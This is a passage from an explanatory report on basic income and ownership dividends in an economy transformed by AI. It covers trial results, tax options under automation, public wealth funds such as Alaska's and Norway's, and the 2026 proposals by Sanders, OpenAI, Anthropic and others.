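The Kenyan trial, run by the charity GiveDirectly, is the only one of the four that paid whole communities. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) covers roughly the first two years. People did about as much work in total but moved from wage work on farms to self-employment. The number of businesses outside farming rose by 25 percent, and their net revenue nearly doubled. Two of the five researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly, but the team registered its main outcomes in advance, which makes it harder to report only the favorable ones.

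The US government tested a negative income tax in four experiments between 1968 and 1980. People still cite them, but Vivalt and colleagues list serious flaws, including mistakes in the random assignment and participants who dropped out or misreported their income. Misreporting is especially a problem for a negative income tax, because someone who hides earnings gets a bigger payment.

### What recipients said about their lives

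The results on well-being are less consistent. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) found large improvements in mental health and well-being in Germany. In Texas and Illinois, well-being improved in the first year and then fell back to the level of the comparison group, although the payments continued. One possible reason is that the German recipients saved more, while the Americans seem to have spent nearly everything and so built up no lasting savings.

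Finnish basic income recipients reported less depression, loneliness and mental strain. According to *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment*, health records also show that recipients used fewer psychiatric drugs and saw doctors less often for mental health problems, but these gains largely faded after the payments ended.

In Kenya the monthly payments reduced depression more than a single lump sum did, even though the lump sum helped local business at least as much. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people who had put the whole sum into a business knew they would have nothing left if it failed. So a payment that people can count on may be worth more to them than the same money all at once.

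### Why the trials don't settle the question

Recipients in the Texas and Illinois trial did not have to pay for it. Private donors supplied the money, according to Texas Standard's *$1,000-a-month pilot in Texas and Illinois shows mixed results for low-income families*. The payments counted as gifts, so recipients owed no tax on them, and legislators protected their other benefits, as the US government's Pathways to Work notes. Social Europe's *Basic income* criticizes Finland's trial for leaving out the taxes that a general scheme would need. A 12 percent surcharge would take about $120 of every extra $1,000 that someone earned. The trials show how people react to extra money, but under a national scheme people would also keep less of their pay for each hour of work.

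The trials were also too small to change the labor market around them. If all Germans worked an hour less, employers might raise wages or buy more machines, but a change among 107 people wouldn't lead them to do either. The Kenyan villages come closer to showing these wider effects, and wages did rise there. But the payments were worth about 15 percent of what similar villages spent, and the money came from outside. A country that taxed its own residents to fund a basic income wouldn't get the same boost.

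How people respond to a basic income also depends on how long they expect it to last. A 30-year-old who will need a job again in three years has good reason not to give up her career now. In Kenya, some villages were promised a monthly payment for 12 years, and others got the same payment for only two. Both groups had received about the same amount by the time of the survey, but businesses grew less in the two-year villages. A three-year trial therefore can't show what Americans would do with a payment for life.

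Above all, everyone in these trials lived in an economy that needed workers. When an American works an hour less today, the country loses that hour's output. If a machine could do the same work for less, nobody else would lose much. The effect on working hours, which researchers have measured most carefully, would therefore matter least after full automation. The encouraging results may not carry over either. A Kenyan with a little money could open a shop because her village didn't have enough shops, but an American without a job who started a business might have to compete with a fully automated company.

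### From taxing wages to taxing spending

A payment that replaces wages can't rely on taxing wages. Korinek and Lockwood show how quickly that source of revenue would dry up. In their model, the most that a government can collect by taxing labor, as a share of output, is

s / (1 + εs)

where s is labor's share of income and ε measures how strongly people's hours respond to take-home pay. Suppose a 10 percent rise in take-home pay makes people work about 5 percent more, so that ε is 0.5. When labor's share is 60 percent, the maximum is 46 percent of output. When the share is 30 percent, the maximum is 26 percent, which is close to what all American taxes bring in today. When it is 10 percent, even a 95 percent tax on wages would raise only 9.5 percent of output, slightly less than the current cost of $1,000 a month.

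Korinek and Lockwood would therefore move toward taxing consumption. With a 25 percent sales tax, someone with $100 can buy $80 worth of goods, the same as if the $100 were taxed at 20 percent. But the sales tax applies to spending from any source, including wealth that people already had. It also doesn't penalize saving. A 30 percent tax on investment income cuts a 5 percent return to 3.5 percent, so money saved for 30 years buys 35 percent less, while money spent immediately buys as much as before. A constant sales tax makes buying now and buying later more expensive by the same proportion.

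Consumption is about two thirds of American income, so a consumption tax of roughly 15 percent would pay for a basic income of $1,000 a month. People with no other income would pay the tax too, so their $12,000 a year would buy only about $10,400 worth of goods at pre-tax prices. They would still be far better off than without the payment.

In the model's extreme case, where nobody earns wages, a high enough consumption tax with equal payments to everyone could make people's consumption as nearly equal as the government wanted. In practice, people would evade the tax or make things at home to avoid it. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax investment income as a backup, although this discourages saving. They would also tax rents, which are returns above what is needed to make an investment worthwhile, such as monopoly profits and the income from radio spectrum or satellite orbits.

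A more basic problem is that the very rich spend little of what they earn. An owner who makes $1 billion a year and spends $20 million would pay $3 million under a 15 percent consumption tax, or 0.3 percent of his income. He or his heirs would pay more if they later spent the rest. But if owners reinvest their income forever, or if AI systems come to control the capital and use it for their own purposes, a consumption tax would never apply to most of the economy's output.

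### Taxing capital directly

For that situation, Korinek and Lockwood compare AI capital to a growing tree and ask how much people should harvest each year. In their simplest model, the best tax depends only on how much people prefer consuming now to later, and is about 4 percent of the capital a year. If people are equally patient but care more about keeping their consumption steady, and the capital grows by 20 percent a year before tax, the best tax rises to about 11 percent. The higher tax brings in more at first, but it slows the capital's growth from 15 percent a year to 7 percent, so after about 13 years the lower tax would bring in more.

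Trammell and Patel want a steeply progressive tax on capital much sooner, because they also care about who owns things. A flat tax on consumption would let ownership keep concentrating even if everyone received a payment. They admit that their tax would slow growth. In today's economy, growth comes mainly from better technology, so lower saving doesn't slow it permanently. If machines could build more machines without people, growth would depend directly on how much income owners reinvested. For example, if capital earned 20 percent a year and owners reinvested all of it, a tax that took a quarter of this income for people to spend would cut growth from 20 percent to 15 percent. After 20 years, the economy would be less than half as large as without the tax. It would still be 16 times its original size, so the slower growth seems acceptable if it lets everyone share in the gains.

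Capital flight is a more serious difficulty. Owners rarely need to move a factory abroad, because they can build the next one there instead. In Trammell and Patel's example, an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and the first raises its tax. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the investor has to redirect new investment for around a decade before the second country has twice as much capital as the first. If capital earns 100 percent, this takes at most a year. Factories without workers could also go almost anywhere, including the open sea and outer space.

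Countries could agree on a common tax, and large ones can sometimes force small ones to cooperate. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America. Trammell and Patel fear that such threats wouldn't work after full automation, because a tax haven that attracted enough capital could outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

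Land can't move, and taxing it doesn't reduce the amount of it. But natural resources earn only about 5 percent of the world's income, and a tax couldn't take more than that because nobody would want to own land if the tax were higher than the rent. If the share were the same in the United States, taking all of it would cover about half the cost of giving every American adult $1,000 a month. The share is much higher if it includes city land, which is valuable because of the people nearby, but Trammell and Patel think the limit on such taxes would fall back to about 5 percent if capital could move anywhere. A land tax could still provide a decent minimum income in a much richer economy, since 5 percent of an economy ten times as large is half of today's output, but it couldn't do much about how the other 95 percent of income is distributed.

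Taxing large inheritances is probably the least damaging way to tax wealth. People care less about what they leave their heirs than about what they will spend themselves, and about half of what they leave is money they would have spent had they lived longer. Taxing inheritances should therefore discourage saving less than taxing people's wealth while they are alive. But an inheritance tax raises money only when owners die, so if people lived much longer, the revenue would come much later.

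### Robots, tokens and countries without AI companies

A tax on machines could fund payments to the people those machines replace. Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI and robot services when consumers buy them, but not the robots and chips that companies use in production, because taxing those would discourage useful investment. They set aside whether taxes should also influence which technologies companies adopt.

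*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives a reason to tax automation. In its model, a firm that automates a job keeps all the savings, but the lost wages reduce spending at every firm. With ten equal firms, nine tenths of the lost sales fall on the other firms, so each firm automates more than is good for the group. A basic income raises living standards but doesn't change a firm's incentive to automate, because workers receive it whether or not they lose their jobs. A tax on automation would reduce that incentive. The argument depends on lost wages reducing total spending, which is more likely in a slump than in an investment boom.

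Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare many of these taxes in one framework, published in September. It is too general to produce numerical forecasts. They point out that an equal payment doesn't reduce the dollar gap between rich and poor by itself, so its effect depends on who pays for it. (It does reduce the ratio. If one person has $20,000 and another $200,000, giving each of them $12,000 cuts the ratio from 10 to about 6.6.)

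They expect chips and robots to become the bottleneck once AI can do every essential task. The owners of this hardware would then receive nearly all income, while AI software would be so plentiful that it earned almost nothing. A basic income funded by a tax on hardware would continue to reduce inequality. A token tax, which charges for the use of AI models, might help at first but would gradually become irrelevant.

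That conclusion about software depends on competition keeping it cheap. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) assumes instead that the owners of AI models can keep charging for them, and sets their income at about an eighth of all output. A country like Britain would pay much of that to American companies as license fees. Taxing its own rich residents wouldn't recover the money, so it would have to tax the companies' sales in Britain or the fees as they left the country. In Wossnig's simulation, if a government promises a universal income without taxing enough to pay for it, its debt eventually grows faster than the economy.

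Whichever tax funds it, the payment also has to keep up with economic growth. If the economy grew by 15 percent a year and the payment stayed at $12,000, its cost would fall from nearly 10 percent of GDP to about 2.4 percent in ten years. Recipients could buy as much as before if prices didn't rise, but they would fall far behind the owners of capital. Growiec and colleagues propose linking the payment to income from capital, and they expect owners to lobby for slower increases.

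### What Amodei, Musk and Altman now propose

*Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) collects recent statements by three executives whose companies would probably pay some of these taxes. Dario Amodei of Anthropic treats basic income as a fallback. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, he thinks much of the workforce will probably need long-term support, which governments could fund by taxing AI companies or raising the capital gains tax. Until then, he prefers measures such as wage insurance and incentives for employers to keep workers. *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (Hogg, 2026) reports that he also expects fast growth to make the taxes affordable.

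Elon Musk predicts that work will become optional within 10 to 20 years and that everyone will have a "universal high income", so nobody needs to save. In the remarks that Knight quotes, Musk doesn't explain who would pay for it. If Trammell and Patel are right, telling people not to save is terrible advice, because those who own nothing when wages disappear will have only the universal income to live on.

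The belief of OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI might make a basic income necessary was the driving force behind the trial in Texas and Illinois, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. In May 2026 he said he no longer thought fixed payments alone would be enough. He now wants citizens to own a share of what AI produces, perhaps through a public fund or an allotment of computing power.

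### Depending on whoever governs

People who live on a state payment depend on whoever controls the state. A government could stop paying its critics or require recipients to behave in ways it approves of. It could also leave the payment unchanged for years while the economy grew, which would attract much less attention.

Supporters can answer that most people already depend on an employer. Bernhard and colleagues note that a basic income gives people something to fall back on without anyone supervising them, so a worker with an abusive boss can afford to quit. Finnish recipients were also more confident than other unemployed people that they could influence society, which suggests the payment had not made them submissive. But it is much harder to leave a government than an employer. The Finnish recipients also had no reason to fear losing their €560 if they voted for the wrong party.

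Paying everyone offers some protection against officials who would use the payments to punish people they dislike. Officials have many chances to do this when they decide which applicants are poor enough or trying hard enough to find work, and far fewer when every adult gets the same amount. Cutting the payment would also anger nearly every voter, and fear of that kind of anger is a large part of why politicians are careful with pensions. This protects the majority better than it protects minorities, because voters who would never cut their own payments might be willing to exclude immigrants or people with criminal records.

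A constitution could fix the payment as a share of national income and leave the calculation to an independent agency. That would make quiet cuts harder, but somebody would still have to enforce the constitution against a government that ignored it.

Trammell and Patel would rather redistribute capital than only its income, because they think ownership keeps power more widely spread. They see little point in keeping private property if the state collects the returns and hands them out. Owners also depend on the state to enforce their property rights, but taking someone's shares is more conspicuous than leaving a payment out of next year's budget.

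The objection is more serious when more of people's income comes from the state. Someone who earns $48,000 and receives a basic income of $12,000 would be angry to lose the payment, but could live without it and go on strike to get it back. Someone with no other income could do neither. A basic income is therefore safest while people still have jobs, and anyone who wants it to outlast those jobs should try to secure it before employers stop needing workers.

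## Ownership dividends: public funds and personal stakes

Shareholders collect dividends without working, and no official decides each year whether they deserve the money. If automation moves income from workers to owners, one response is to make everybody an owner, so that people who lose wages to automation also gain from it.

The idea predates modern AI. In 1964 the British economist James Meade imagined an automated economy in which a few people own nearly everything and many of the rest work as their servants. He wanted property to be spread widely, and later proposed that the state own about half of all company shares, leave management to private business and pay out the returns as a "social dividend".

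In *The Capitalist Manifesto* (1958), the American lawyer Louis Kelso and the philosopher Mortimer Adler argued that workers needed to own capital because machines were doing a growing share of the production. Kelso invented the employee stock ownership plan. A trust borrows money to buy a company's shares for its employees, and the company repays the loan out of profits, so workers don't need savings to become owners. The Harvard economist Richard Freeman also favored employee ownership in his 2015 paper *Who owns the robots rules the world*.

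Employee ownership helps only people whom a company has hired. An accountant with shares in her firm would have something to fall back on if software replaced her, but a 20-year-old who never finds a job would get nothing. Sam Altman's essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) proposed dividing company shares and cash equally among all American adults. Each year, large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value, and landowners would pay 2.5 percent of the value of their land in cash. If nobody sold their shares, citizens would own 22 percent of those companies after ten years and half after 27. Altman estimated that each adult would get about $13,500 a year within a decade.

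### Who would control the assets

Proposals of this kind differ mainly in how much control they give citizens over capital, according to *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI.

| Scheme | Who owns the assets | Who controls them | Can a citizen sell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Private owners | Private owners, within the law | Has nothing to sell |
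| Public wealth fund | The state | Officials who run the fund | No |
| Universal basic capital | Each citizen | Each citizen, as a shareholder | Yes, unless the law forbids it |
| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Each citizen | Each citizen, who can also shut equipment down | Depends on the rules |

Owning shares has an advantage over taxing companies, because the owner receives dividends wherever the company moves. That would help with capital flight, but only for companies already in the portfolio. For example, a fund that owned half of today's AI companies would have no stake in a rival founded abroad next year.

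People could also buy shares with a basic income, so the government needs a reason to give them shares instead of cash. Trammell and Ho give three reasons. First, people who have always lived on wages may save too little. Second, concentrated ownership could let the richest dominate politics, so spreading ownership protects everyone, including those who would have preferred cash. Third, a large fund can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers.

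The ranking by control looks less convincing for ordinary shareholders. Someone who owns one 340-millionth of a company has no real influence over it, and American retail investors vote only about 30 percent of their shares. If people hold index funds, which buy a little of every company in a market, the fund's managers usually vote the shares on their behalf. Trammell and Ho accept that a democratically run public fund that used its votes aggressively might give people more control than they would have as millions of scattered shareholders.

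Their most radical option is kill switches, which they offer mainly to illustrate the principle. Each citizen would own some actual equipment and could switch it off, much as workers withdraw their labor in a strike. This is a better substitute for a strike than Trammell and Patel's disgruntled worker with a virus. If everyone owned an equal share of the machines and one person in a million switched theirs off, production would fall by a millionth, so people could do much damage only if many of them shared a grievance. But machines aren't equally important, and whoever owned a piece of the power grid could stop everyone else's robots too.

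### Alaska and Norway

In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to put part of the state's oil revenue into a permanent fund. It now holds $91 billion, or roughly $123,000 per resident, according to *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026). Since 1982 the fund has paid a yearly dividend to nearly every resident, including children. The dividend peaked at more than $3,200 in 2022 and is $1,200 for 2026.

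Alaska's dividend doesn't seem to have made people stop working. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a combination of other states that had resembled it before the payments began. Employment was no lower in Alaska, although the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that recipients spent much of the money locally, which created jobs and offset any work that people gave up. The dividend is also far too small to live on.

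For more than three decades, Alaska paid the dividend set by a formula in state law. Then oil prices collapsed, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the 2016 dividend. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled the next year that legislators had to approve the money annually, like any other spending. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 on a promise to restore the full dividend, but the legislature has usually approved much less. Alaska has no income tax or statewide sales tax, so larger dividends leave less money for schools and roads. In 2025 the dividend was $1,000, less than a third of what the formula would have produced.

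Norway avoids this fight by paying no dividend. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) reports that the country's oil fund manages well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen. The government aims to spend about 3 percent of the fund a year, roughly $11,700 per citizen, through its ordinary budget, which pays for services such as hospitals and universities. A sick person therefore benefits more than a healthy one, but nobody has a personal share to point to if a future government spends the money badly.

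Norway could build such a fund because it had a lot of oil and few people. An American fund of the same size per citizen would hold more than $130 trillion, about four times US GDP.

### Shares in each person's name

The US Congress created a small version of universal basic capital in 2025 with "Trump Accounts". The government puts $1,000 into an account for each American child born from 2025 through 2028. The money goes into low-cost funds that track the US stock market, and the child can't withdraw it before the year she turns 18. Families can add up to $5,000 a year.

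At a return of 7 percent, the government's $1,000 would grow to about $3,400 in 18 years. Withdrawing 4 percent of that each year would provide $135. A child whose parents added the full $5,000 every year would have about $173,000. So although the accounts make nearly every child an owner, they could easily increase inequality among children.

An older American example has lasted much longer. In 1971 Congress settled the land claims of Alaska Natives by creating corporations that received 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion. About 80,000 people got shares, usually 100 each. The law at first banned sales of the shares for 20 years, and Congress then extended the ban unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it. The shares have stayed in Native hands for more than half a century. But people born after the law passed got none automatically, so they had to inherit shares or wait for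 their corporation to vote to issue new ones. Any one-time grant of capital has this problem, which a public fund can avoid by paying newborns too.

Russia shows what can happen without a ban on sales. In 1992 it gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Prices were soaring and many people needed cash, so they sold their vouchers cheaply, and company managers and a small number of investors ended up with much of the country's industry. Selling may have been reasonable, since a family that can't pay its rent has good reason to sell a share that might be valuable years later.

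Banning sales would prevent this, but it would also take away much of what makes the shares property. Someone who can't sell her shares, choose which ones she holds or influence the company has little more than a right to a yearly payment.

### The proposals of 2026

Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced the largest proposal in June. His *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes a one-time 50 percent tax on the biggest AI companies, payable in stock. Fortune (2026) puts the threshold for the tax at $200 million in annual sales. Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations.

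Seven commissioners would run the fund and use its votes to block decisions they thought would hurt the public. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders mainly argues that AI companies built their products on the knowledge and creative work of millions of people. The bill has not become law.

OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in both AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. The company left open where the money would come from, according to The Decoder, and OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls these ideas early and exploratory. In July, news broke that OpenAI might give the government a 5 percent stake in the company and wanted other AI developers to do the same. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest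 investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and said a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*, an investors' newsletter, reported no sign that the other developers had agreed.

Donald Trump has said he wants Americans to be partners in AI, though he prefers voluntary deals. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports that supporters of the idea in the industry had stakes of 1 to 5 percent in mind. His administration has already made about 30 investments, worth $27 billion in total, in companies such as Intel and U.S. Steel, but according to Schena, the income has no defined purpose and nobody receives a dividend. The plan for AI companies seems to have stalled. In October, *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) cited a report that Altman had privately rejected giving up a stake, and an interview in which Trump said only that he might do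 something like that.

Anthropic supports personal accounts instead. It wants everyone to have one, with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI.

In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), Liam Byrne, a Labour member of the British Parliament, proposes a different way to get the shares. His National AI Dividend Fund would take a share of the gains when the state had helped to create them by contributing money, data or infrastructure. Some companies that want to build data centers in Britain must wait until 2033 to connect to the electricity grid, so the government could ask for good terms in return for connecting them sooner. This looks more like a business transaction than a tax, and companies could refuse. It would also leave Britain with little claim on AI systems that run elsewhere.

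These ideas are popular. In *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*, Tilo (2026) reports that 69 percent of 1,690 American adults surveyed by the polling firm Verasight supported transferring half the stock of the largest AI companies to a public fund, and 64 percent still did when the question mentioned Sanders. But only 30 percent said they trusted the government more than leading AI developers to judge whether a model was safe, the sort of decision Sanders's commissioners might make. Support could also fall once opponents told people what the transfer might do to their retirement savings. Byrne cites a British poll from May in which 65 percent expected the economic benefits of AI to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7 percent expected them to be shared fairly.

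### What the funds would pay

A fund that pays out about 4 percent of its value a year has a fair chance of lasting indefinitely. Sanders uses 5 percent to get a payment of more than $1,000 per person.

| Fund | Value | Yearly payment at 4 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of OpenAI | $43 billion | $5 per American |
| 5 percent of all the companies in Sanders's plan | $700 billion | About $80 per American |
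| Half of those companies | $7 trillion | About $800 per American |
| A fund that could replace a basic income of $1,000 a month | $80 trillion | $12,000 per adult |

The first row uses OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. At today's prices, none of the 2026 proposals would come close to replacing anyone's wages.

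But the payments would grow with the companies. If AI eventually made them ten times as valuable, half of their stock would pay about $8,000 per American, or $32,000 for a family of four. Unlike a fixed basic income, a dividend automatically keeps up with an economic boom if the fund owns the right assets.

Most funds also take a long time to build. Alaska waited six years to pay its first dividend. On Patel's podcast, Imas said universal basic capital would do nothing for someone who needed help in six months, and he expects governments to combine it with faster measures such as a negative income tax.

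Sanders's tax would create a full-sized fund at once, but it might not be worth $7 trillion for long. Cameron argues that investors would pay less for companies whose new half-owner openly wanted to slow them down. He also points out that technology companies pay very small dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares, and the votes attached to them, to pay people.

That loss would be gradual. If the fund sold a twentieth of its shares every year, its stake would fall from 50 percent to 30 percent after ten years and 18 percent after twenty. If share prices rose by 7 percent a year, its remaining shares would be worth more than its entire stake was at the start. The fund could also use its votes to demand larger dividends, which would leave the companies less to spend on research and chips. Over several decades Sanders would probably have to choose between the money and the control, but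 he could have much of both for the first ten years.

### Which shares to own

Patel asked on his podcast what would happen if people owned Anthropic and then an unknown robotics company took over its business. Imas agreed that choosing the assets is the main risk of universal basic capital.

Suppose ten companies are equally valuable today, and in twenty years one of them will be worth twenty times as much and the rest nothing. A fund that buys all ten doubles its money, while a fund that picks one has a 90 percent chance of losing everything. Owning the whole market therefore works well if the winner is already in it, but the winner may be private, foreign or not yet founded.

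A fund of AI stocks is less risky than it sounds because it works partly as insurance. If AI disappoints, the shares may collapse, but most people will still have their wages. The dividend would be large roughly when people needed it. The insurance fails if AI replaces workers without making much money for the companies that develop it. Competition might make AI models so cheap that the profits go to whoever owns chips, robots, power plants or land, as Growiec and colleagues expect. A public fund should probably own those too.

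Sanders says the companies, rather than the federal government, would bear the losses if AI stocks fell. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but as a half-owner it would still take half of any loss, and that would affect people who had come to rely on the dividend.

### A regulator that owns shares

In July the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, while OpenAI was considering giving the government a stake. Axios pointed out the conflict of interest, since an official who delayed a release would lower the value of the government's own shares. Some investors thought the real purpose of giving the government a stake was to win the administration's favor.

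The government's conflict of interest in regulating an AI company grows with the public's stake in it. If delaying an unsafe model would lower the company's value by $50 billion, the public would lose $2.5 billion with a 5 percent stake, or about $7 per person. With a 50 percent stake, it would lose $25 billion, or more than $70 per person, and a president facing an election might worry about voters' dividends.

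Governments already profit from the companies they regulate, because they tax them. The US government taxes corporate profits at 21 percent, so it has a financial interest in OpenAI's success even if it owns no shares. But tax revenue comes from the whole economy. A fund that owned only a few AI companies would give the government a reason to protect those companies in particular, including from new competitors.

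Norway largely avoids the problem because its fund invests only abroad, so the government rarely regulates the companies it owns. An American fund couldn't copy this without leaving out most of the leading AI companies. It could instead hold non-voting shares or have an independent manager. Either option would weaken the public control that Sanders wants, and voters would still care about their dividends.

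### Taking shares or buying them

Trammell said on the same podcast that the government should raise a broad tax and buy shares with the money, rather than seize half of whichever companies happen to be famous. Sanders calls his tax a one-time measure, but it could still deter investment if investors expect it to be repeated. Suppose a project costs $100 million and would be worth $130 million. If investors see an even chance that the government will take half, the project is worth only $97.5 million to them on average, and they won't fund it. Courts might also block a 50 percent tax on stock as an unconstitutional taking of property.

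Buying avoids both problems but is slow and expensive. A 5 percent tax on American consumption would raise about $1.1 trillion a year, so buying $7 trillion of shares would take more than six years even if their price didn't rise. It also transfers less wealth than it seems to, because someone who pays $1,000 in tax and receives $1,000 of shares has only been made to save. The scheme helps poorer people because they pay less tax than the rich and receive the same number of shares.

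According to Zuckerman, economists on both the left and right have warned that the US government would have to borrow to create a fund because it runs a deficit. The Fulcrum proposes borrowing deliberately, by regularly selling ten-year government bonds and investing the money. If the government borrows $100 at 4.5 percent and earns 7 percent, it has $41 left after ten years. If it earns only 2 percent, it loses $33, which taxpayers have to cover.

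### Is property safer than a payment?

Imas prefers universal basic capital because people who live on a government check depend on whoever is in power, while shareholders have property rights.

Alaska shows that the argument doesn't cover public funds. The state constitution protects the money in the fund, but one governor could halve the dividend with a veto. Alaskans own the fund only collectively, and politicians decide their yearly payment just as they would decide a basic income.

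Accounts in people's own names have a better record. From 2005 the British government paid at least £250 into an investment account for every child born since September 2002. A new government ended the scheme for children born from 2011 onward to save money, but the children who already had accounts kept them because the accounts were their property.

Even personal accounts aren't always safe from governments. Argentina took over its private pension system in 2008, including savings of nearly $30 billion. In 2010 Hungary told about three million people to move their private pension savings to the state or lose future rights to a state pension, and nearly all of them complied. Both governments were short of money, and the savings were large and easy to find. A government could also take most of the income from people's shares without seizing the shares themselves, for example by taxing dividends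 at 80 percent.

Public pensions are only a promise of future payments, and the United States has kept paying them since 1940 because so many voters rely on them. So a benefit's legal form seems to matter less than how many people would lose from a cut and whether they can punish the government for it. Personal shares are probably still somewhat safer than a yearly payment, but they too need voters who can defend them.

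### Does an owner have standing?

Capita's *The New Commons* (2025) argues that wealth created by self-improving machines belongs to everyone in the way Alaska's oil does, and that tying dignity to paid work makes no sense when there is little paid work to do. On this view, people who receive the dividend have no reason to feel ashamed, because they are collecting what is already theirs, just as shareholders collect dividends without having to prove that they are looking for a job.

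This could well remove the stigma of living on public money, but a person can still not feel needed. Calling the cash payments in the Bangladeshi refugee camps a dividend would not have given recipients anything to do.

Alaska can't settle the question, because most adults there also work and $1,200 isn't enough to live on. The Native corporations may be more instructive. Their shareholders elect the boards and can run for them, and many of the corporations favor shareholders when they hire. Those roles could give people some of the respect that a check can't. But a corporation needs only a few directors, and it can offer jobs only while it still needs workers.
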